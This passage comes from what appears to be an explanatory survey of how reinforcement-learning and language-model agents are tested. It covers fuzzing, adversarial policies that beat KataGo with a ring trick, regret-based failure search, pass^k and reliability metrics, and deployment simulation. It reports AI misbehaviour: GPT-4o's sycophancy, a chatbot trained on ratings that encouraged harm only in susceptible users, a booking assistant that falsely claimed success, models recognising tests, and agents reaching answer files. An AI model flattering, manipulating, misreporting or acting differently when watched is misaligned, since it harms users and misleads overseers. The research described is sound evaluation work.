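| Method | Failures, BipedalWalker | Failures, CARLA | Kinds of failure, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
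| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

On BipedalWalker, random testing found more failures than four of the five specialised methods, mainly because it spends no time choosing the next test. The specialised methods did better in CARLA, where three of them beat random testing, although the counts varied widely between runs. Random testing does well partly because these agents fail fairly often, in 1.6% of random BipedalWalker cases and 7.2% of CARLA cases. It would do far worse on the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes.

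The number of failures a method finds is a poor measure of their variety. MDPFuzz found the most failures in CARLA, but they were of only two kinds. Different methods also found failures from almost entirely different starting situations, so finding no failures with one method is weak evidence that another would find none.

### Training to the tests

Kang and colleagues also retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the failures each method had found, then tested it again for 12 hours. The table shows the change in the number of failures compared with the original agent.

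| Source of the failures used in retraining | Retested with the same method | Retested with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | 42% fewer | 15% more |
| MDPFuzz | 20% fewer | 11% fewer |
| G-Model | 14% fewer | 28% more |
| SeqDivFuzz | 12% fewer | 18% fewer |
| CureFuzz | No change | 48% more |

A developer who used QDFuzz for both retraining and retesting would see the largest improvement in the table, but random testing found more failures in the retrained agent than in the original. In a separate set of 1,000 random situations, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Most of the retrained agent's failures were regressions, in situations the original agent had handled.

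Retraining on the failures one method finds can also reduce the failures that other methods find. Retraining on the SeqDivFuzz failures reduced the number that every method found, by between 2% and 80%. But the developer could learn this only by testing with other methods. Hand-written tests, like a test set, also need replacing once an engineer has adjusted the robot to pass them.

### Choosing tests for teams of agents

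Kang's comparison covers agents that act alone. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting situations in which several trained agents fail to work together.

Their method relies on the agents' own forecasts. Each agent has a network that estimates the future reward from every action it could take. The agents share a reward, so their estimates for their best actions should roughly agree. If one agent expects 100 points and the other expects 20, at least one of them is wrong, and they may be about to act on incompatible plans. For a starting state s, the disagreement is

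D(s) = Σ |Qᵢ(s) − Qⱼ(s)|, summing over all pairs of agents i and j

where Qᵢ(s) is agent i's estimate for its best action. The program runs a test only if D is above a threshold, which it sets at the 90% quantile of D in 25 ordinary episodes. Calculating D requires no simulation, so rejecting an unpromising test costs almost nothing.

In one game, an agent that can speak but not move has to guide another to a landmark. A genetic search that used this filter found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The filter helped in most set-ups but not all. In one version of a game with three agents, random tests chosen by the filter produced failures less often than unfiltered ones.

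The average also hid failures in a coin-collecting game. When the agents shared one network, each guided method chose episodes whose average reward was 10% to 29% higher than that of random episodes. Yet 13% to 25% of the chosen episodes were failures, compared with 8.6% of random ones, because the guided methods chose more episodes with very high or very low rewards.

Gross and colleagues define a failure as a return in roughly the lowest 5% of random episodes, so their tests will miss any harm that the reward function leaves out. The filter also misses disagreements that develop later in an episode. And it can't compare an agent with a human partner, because the program has no access to the human's forecast of future reward.

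### Later research with Overcooked

Other researchers have since confirmed that unfamiliar kitchen states cause many of the failures in Overcooked. For *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with agents from the game's public demonstration. When they left plates on several counters, the agents made no real progress. Some stood in a corner, and some kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

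Gessler and colleagues then trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself, and measured their average scores when paired with each other. They repeated the training with varied starting states. At intervals, they let all the agents play together and saved every tenth state. Later training episodes started from those states, but each agent still trained only with copies of itself.

| Kitchen | Score with other agents, usual starts | Score with other agents, varied starts |
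|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

In two easier kitchens, the scores were already high and barely changed. These results differ from those of Knott and colleagues, whose agents gained robustness from varied starts but earned the same validation reward or less, so the trade-off in that earlier study is not a general rule. The results probably differ because the later study took its added states from games between the same kinds of agents as in the evaluation. The evaluation therefore included many situations that the agents had practised, and their improvement raised the average reward.

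Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether an agent has experienced enough states, and much less whether it can coordinate with a partner who has different habits. If so, some of the earlier study's partner tests may really be state tests. Diverse starts raised scores on partner tests in that study, although they changed only the states in which training began. *OvercookedV2* adds kitchens where players have different information, and wide experience of states is not enough there.

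Knott and colleagues trained each agent for a single kitchen and called for more varied layouts. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, generated kitchens automatically and made sure a human-robot team could complete the task in each one. Different kitchens led to different teamwork even when the robot used the same planning program, so a test suite for one kitchen may miss problems that appear in another.

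*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains agents in generated kitchens. Its program takes the walls from one of five standard kitchens, puts the pots, plates and onions in random places that players can reach, and rotates the result. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the kitchen and the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They report that over 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, and that almost all of them varied only the partners. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained for a single kitchen failed, while agents trained on varied kitchens and partners did best. These agents also earned the highest average return with 73 human players.

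Zhang and colleagues judged their agents by average return and questionnaires, not by hand-written tests. Every episode took place in a new kitchen, so average return was enough to expose the agents that couldn't handle one.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) likewise judged robustness by scores and by which agent people preferred. In their first experiment, 59 participants each played twenty 45-second rounds. The total was less than 15 hours of play, so a situation that arises once in 100 hours would probably not have occurred.

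## Training opponents to find weaknesses

Fuzzing, boundary search and failure search all look for starting situations that an agent handles badly. A developer can also train a second agent, an *adversary*, that acts throughout the episode to make the first one fail. The rule the adversary learns for choosing actions is called an *adversarial policy*.

The developer freezes the agent, trains the adversary against it, and reports how often the adversary succeeds and how much compute its training used. Both figures are needed because a 5% success rate is weak evidence that the agent is robust if the adversary trained for only ten minutes.

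### Average and worst-case win rates

An agent's average win rate in a two-player game, like its average reward, depends on which opponents it meets. Its worst-case win rate is its lowest win rate against any possible opponent, however unlikely.

An agent's average win rate can be very different from its worst-case win rate. Suppose a program beats every ordinary opponent but loses 97% of its games against one unusual style of play. If one opponent in 1,000 plays that way, the average win rate is still 99.9%, while the worst-case win rate is at most 3%. It could be lower, because a better adversary might win even more often. For the same reason, an adversary's failure to beat the program proves little, since the adversary's training may have gone badly.

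Researchers increasingly use trained opponents to compare agents. *GARIP* (2026) trains a new opponent against each frozen policy in games such as Connect Four, Othello and Hex, and gives the opponents in each comparison a fixed amount of training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does much the same for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a game of bids and bluffs. Opponents trained against an early version won about one point per round but won less against later versions. The agent learnt by *self-play*, meaning games against itself, so ordinary training can make an agent harder to exploit as well as stronger on average.

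### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go is a good test of how far that improvement extends, because the best Go programs are far stronger than people. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learnt by self-play. It picks moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play.

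In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen KataGo network. They could run the network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Each adversary learnt only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so they trained it first against early versions without search and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

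The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's own training used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The researchers trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it doesn't. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, sometimes until one move before, so its forecast gives no useful warning, as with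 the CoinRun agent.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, undefended KataGo network at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Professionals lose to KataGo but would easily beat the adversary, so a ranking based on average results would place the adversary far below KataGo.

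One of the researchers, a Go expert, learnt the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other top programs.

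KataGo is still very hard to beat with ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he had a two-stone head start, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The researcher who knew the trick could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win, though the comparison is loose because the versions and settings differed.

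### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

The weakness is easy to explain to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against it.

The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who had started a small share of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary never beat the defended program. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against that program, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the old trick. The retraining took 8% of the computing used for the defence.

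In the second, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but it often lost to the ninth, which it had not trained against.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best human players, but the same kind of attack worked against it. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without retraining.

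The table shows how the results depend on search. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Undefended KataGo | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
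| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues don't give a search depth for the 92% figure in their introduction, so it isn't directly comparable with these rows. More search helped the defender in every case, sometimes by a lot. Another new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Any claim about a program's robustness should therefore include the search depth.

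The defences partly worked. At 4,096 visits, the new adversaries won less often than the original had against undefended KataGo, and the one that beat the nine-round program took more compute to train. But the nine-round program became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits. A developer who judged the two by their games against each other would have chosen the undefended version, even though it was less robust.

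### Why beating known attacks is not enough

After KataGo's developers added positions from two newer adversaries to its training, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network.

The 0% came from 200 games. By the rule of three, that limits KataGo's failure rate against that adversary to about 1.5%, but it sets no limit for any other adversary. Once a developer has trained an agent on an attack, the agent's score against that attack is closer to a training score than to a validation score, as with the walking robot retrained on fuzzing failures.

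In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer suggests why the weakness persists. Rings can differ in size, in the state of the group inside, in how firmly their stones connect, and in many other ways. These differences combine to produce an enormous number of situations. They rarely arise in self-play, and what the network learns about one doesn't carry over well to others. An adversary isn't rewarded for exploring further once it has found one or two that work, so fixing those still leaves the rest for the next adversary to exploit.

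A meaningful test therefore requires an adversary trained after the defence is finished. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. It describes the network as more robust, though still vulnerable, on positions from the original attack. This is progress against a known weakness, but it doesn't show how the network would fare against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

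It is less clear how vulnerable the current KataGo is. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that its developers began releasing in May 2024, so the win rates they reported don't show how often their attacks would beat the version people use now.

### The cost of defeat

Any agent short of perfect play will lose to some opponent, so the existence of a successful adversary is a low bar. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing it takes to train one. For a chosen win rate, such as 50%, the *cost of defeat* is

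cost of defeat = the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least that often

The adversary may use no more computing per move than the agent. Otherwise it could win just by searching more deeply.

Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment can give only an upper limit on the compute needed to train one that wins half its games. An adversary trained with 9% as much compute as the May 2024 network beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, so the compute needed is at most 9% of the network's own. The limit is never above 100%, because a developer could repeat the agent's training and get an equal opponent. For the nine-round program, the ninth adversary used 26% as much compute but won only 42% of games at the same number of visits, so the 26% figure does not provide an upper limit for winning half.

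The ratio of the adversary's training compute to the victim's also depends on what the developer counts. The adversary that beat the vision transformer used 467% as much compute as its victim, because that figure includes the original adversary's training and the transformer had trained only briefly. The additional training alone used about 73% as much compute as the transformer's. Estimates of the victim's compute can change too. Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute, whereas Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%.

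The amount of computing needed to find a weakness can be a poor guide to how hard the weakness is to use again. Training the original adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, but the Go expert needed only the adversary's game records to learn the attack.

For that reason, Tseng and colleagues also ask whether the agent makes mistakes that a person would avoid. They call a system *human-robust* in a given environment if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could escape the attacks almost every time.

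### Unrepresentative opponents

One could object that nobody plays like these adversaries. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without anyone exploiting the ring weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. For someone choosing a practice partner in 2021, the relevant measure was KataGo's results against ordinary players, which were excellent.

But the distribution of opponents can change once someone publishes a weakness. Suppose KataGo wins every ordinary game and loses 97% of games against people who use the trick. If they make up a tenth of its opponents, its average win rate falls to about 90%, although the program hasn't changed. This is another example of people adapting to a deployed policy, and no one could have predicted the drop from the average measured before publication.

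The weight given to the worst case should therefore depend on whether anyone gains from making the agent fail. An online opponent wants to win, and a fraudster who finds a flaw in an automated trading system can exploit it every day. But the kitchen robot's partner usually wants the soup delivered, so a weakness that requires forty precisely timed steps is unlikely to matter there unless something simpler also triggers it.

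### Partners who can defeat any agent

The unrestricted worst case has a more basic problem in cooperative tasks, where a partner can make any robot fail. In Go, the opponent is supposed to try to make the program lose, and a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. But if a developer trains the kitchen robot's partner to minimise the number of soups served, the partner can just stand in front of the serving counter. Every robot then gets a return of zero, so the worst case can't distinguish a good robot from a useless one, and training against such a partner wouldn't teach a robot much.

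It helps to measure the robot's regret instead of its return. Regret is the difference between the best return possible with the same partner and the return the robot actually gets. If a capable robot could earn 60 points alone while its partner is on the phone, the regret is 60 minus the points the robot earns.

| Partner | Best possible return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the serving counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
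| Stops to answer the phone | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An adversary that maximises regret will look for the phone call rather than block the counter, but its behaviour may still be implausible. A partner who jumps in front of the robot whenever it lifts a pan might cause high regret, because a very cautious robot could cope, but few real people act like that. The developer therefore also has to limit the adversary, for example to behaviour resembling recordings of real cooks. If those limits are too tight, the test will miss unusual people, and if they are too loose, it will produce failures that nobody needs to fix.

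### Varied failures in simulated football

A single adversary tends to keep exploiting one weakness, but a developer who wants to repair an agent needs to find a variety of them. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) developed MADRID, a search method that looks for varied weaknesses. They used it to test TiZero, a system trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football.

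MADRID changes the starting positions of the players and the ball. To estimate regret, it compares TiZero with 51 *reference policies*: 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple built-in bots. A goal for the team being evaluated counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0.

1. Divide the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball starts, and keep a separate slot for each combination of area and reference policy.
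2. Fill some slots with random positions.
3. Pick a saved position and shift the players and ball slightly at random.
4. Play short episodes from there, with the reference policy against TiZero and with TiZero against itself. Subtract TiZero's average score from the reference policy's.
5. Save the new position if its slot is empty or if the difference is larger than for the position already there.

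The separate slots keep the search from filling its collection with versions of one failure near one goal. The difference underestimates the true regret because a reference policy may be far from perfect, but it shows that some existing policy can do better from that position.

TiZero did better than the reference policies on average from random starting positions, but a nominally weaker policy outperformed it about 90% of the time from the positions MADRID found. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders also struggled against an opponent who ran slowly with the ball, apparently because they always sprinted and tried to block instead of tackling.

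These positions are more useful to a developer than a single win rate, because each one shows a specific fault that someone can watch and try to correct. The 90% is not a failure probability, because MADRID deliberately collected positions where TiZero did badly, and some of them may never occur in a full match. Each estimate also comes from only four repetitions, and keeping the highest estimates favours lucky results, so a developer should replay the saved positions before relying on their scores. The comparison also won't reveal a weakness that TiZero shares with all 51 reference policies.

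The same search could work in the kitchen if it varied where the cooks, pots and bowls start and used earlier robots as reference policies. A layout in which nobody can reach the serving counter would give every robot zero points, and therefore zero regret. If an earlier robot handled a layout well but the new one did badly, the layout would have high regret, and the developer could add it to the hand-written tests.

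## Reliability measures for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. Developers now train these models partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

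Many tests of language-model agents give a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, so the average reward is the share of attempts that succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes the company's records. The agent receives 1 only if the final records are exactly correct and its messages gave the customer the necessary information.

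### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with the older *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate them, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

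pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent handles one refund request correctly in 6 of 8 runs, and k is 4. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for this task is 21%. Only two runs failed, so every choice of four includes a success and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

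Two agents, A and B, can have the same average reward even though A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| pass@8 | More than 99.99% | 80% |

A tester who runs each task once can't tell these agents apart, however many tasks the test contains. Which agent is better depends on the job. If a program can check the result, as with some coding tasks, agent A is better because it can try again until it succeeds. When an agent issues refunds, a second attempt may come too late. Agent B at least fails on the same requests each time, so once a company has identified those requests, it can send them to a person.

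Real agents fall between two extremes: having the same success rate on every task, and always completing some tasks while always failing the others. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, and 61% if it had always completed the same 61% of tasks and failed the rest.

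*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra resembled agent B. Its average success rate of 58.3% ranked fifth, but its pass^20 of 46.9% ranked second. Kimi-K3 was closer to agent A, since it completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of 17.6%.

The pass^k value also depends on the estimator. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%), but the paper reports a pass^20 of 11.75% because it uses a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes counts as 36% under this estimate and as zero under Yao and colleagues' formula.

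pass^k falls as k grows, so a figure without its k means little. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used an especially strict version on 18 recent models, with simple questions instead of agent tasks. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and a model had to answer all four correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on average success (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the strict measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

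Much of that widening follows mathematically from the scoring rule, because one error in 16 answers fails the whole group. People would struggle to meet that standard too. Four people each answered one question from every group, and all four were right for only 63% of the questions. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrong, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

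An average also depends on task length. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the mean success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. A company that validates an agent on short tasks but deploys it on long ones has a coverage gap, even if the subject matter is the same.

### Twelve measures in four groups

pass^k covers only repetition under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to propose a wider set of measures.

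| Group | Measures | How the tester obtains them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide the success rate under the change by the normal one, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is and compare this with the outcome |
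| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | Have a language model check the record of each run for broken rules and rate the harm |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Agent B scores 1. Agent A's true value is 0.36, but with only five runs per task it would score about 0.49 on average, because five runs often agree by chance. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

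Robustness is a simple ratio. If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, its score is 0.75.

The predictability measures are easier to follow with agent B. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on every task. Its *calibration* is perfect, because 80% of those tasks do succeed, but its confidence gives no clue about which tasks will fail. *Discrimination* measures that second ability: how often a success received higher confidence than a failure. The *Brier score* reflects both. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as

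1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0. Agent B scores 0.84 if it always reports 80%. If it reported 100% on the tasks it can do and 0% on the others, it would score 1.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a violation of maximum severity in one task out of 100 therefore scores 0.99. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

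### Accuracy improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that often require web research, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

Success rates rose steadily over 24 months of releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The separate measures give a more mixed picture:

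- Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats. Some did much worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.
- Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stagnated or got worse.
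- Newer models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers have since added newer models. These were clearly more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker does not include the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that Kelly and colleagues tested.

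The researchers also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is therefore out of date. The researchers also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that host copies, and they blocked access to both.

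How far reliability lags behind success rate depends partly on how improvement is measured. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker has a success rate of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the top-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87. The success rate more than quadruples, but reliability rises by only a quarter. The lag is much smaller when measured by how far each agent falls short of a perfect score, because the failure rate drops by a factor of 3.3 and the reliability shortfall by a factor of 2.4.

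Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also acknowledge that reliability might stop mattering as a separate property if accuracy became high enough, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. They argue that for high-stakes autonomous work, this would require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

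None of these measures would necessarily catch an agent that reliably does the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update with *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. Within three days of completing the release,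 it had changed the model's instructions and begun to restore the previous version.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of each change.

The A/B test involved real people using the real product, so an unrealistic simulator can't explain the mistake. A larger trial would probably not have revealed the problem, because the test measured approval and people may approve of a sycophantic answer.

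### Harm to 2% of users

An average over users can also hide who is harmed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal.

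The researchers made 2% of these users susceptible, which meant that this group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The others rewarded appropriate advice. The trained model learned to use the users' background details to tell the two groups apart, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the susceptible group, even when those details did not openly describe the users as gullible.

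The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm.

They also tried removing conversations that another language model classified as harmful. This often helped, but it backfired in a separate experiment with a booking assistant whose booking tool kept failing. The assistant had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter. Adding the filter stopped these false claims, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

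Susceptible users, at 2%, are not especially rare compared with earlier examples. A random sample of 150 therapy conversations would have a 95% chance of including one. But public benchmarks contain no such users, and the harmful conversations earn high ratings. Even CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, would miss these conversations if the tester calculated it from those ratings. A tester needs conversations like those in training and a definition of harm that doesn't depend on user approval. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise the open encouragement in the therapy conversations but often missed subtler manipulation elsewhere.

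The users were programs, and the researchers decided how they would respond. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm if some users reward it, but it doesn't show how many real users would do so. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often recognise that they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. This can make validation misleading even when the tasks are the same as in deployment. If every validation episode contains signs of a test, validation will not reveal that a model behaves differently without them, just as episodes without dogs will not reveal that the robot misbehaves when it sees one.

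In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested far more often in alignment tests than in real use.

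Artificial tests can also exaggerate misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which a more realistic environment and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks that staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had given to a coding agent and recreates them in a test environment. This helps show whether the task or the environment makes a model suspect that it is being tested. The test can still represent deployment fairly if the task would raise the same suspicion in real use, but if the artificial environment is the cause, the developers need to improve it.

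Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, at OpenAI, went further with *deployment simulation*:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count them again in real conversations to check the forecast.

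On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds where it could be compared with tests made from deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

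For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better overall. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2.

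This method estimates V(new, old), in the notation for environments that adapt, because the new model answers people who were talking to the old one. This mismatch turned out to be a fairly small source of error. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real technical set-ups, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, all the models came from the same series, and a model with new abilities might attract quite different requests.

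Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their actions can change files and databases. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool use. They then showed another model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulating model had both the code and the earlier records, the other model chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

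Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### From a profile to a release decision

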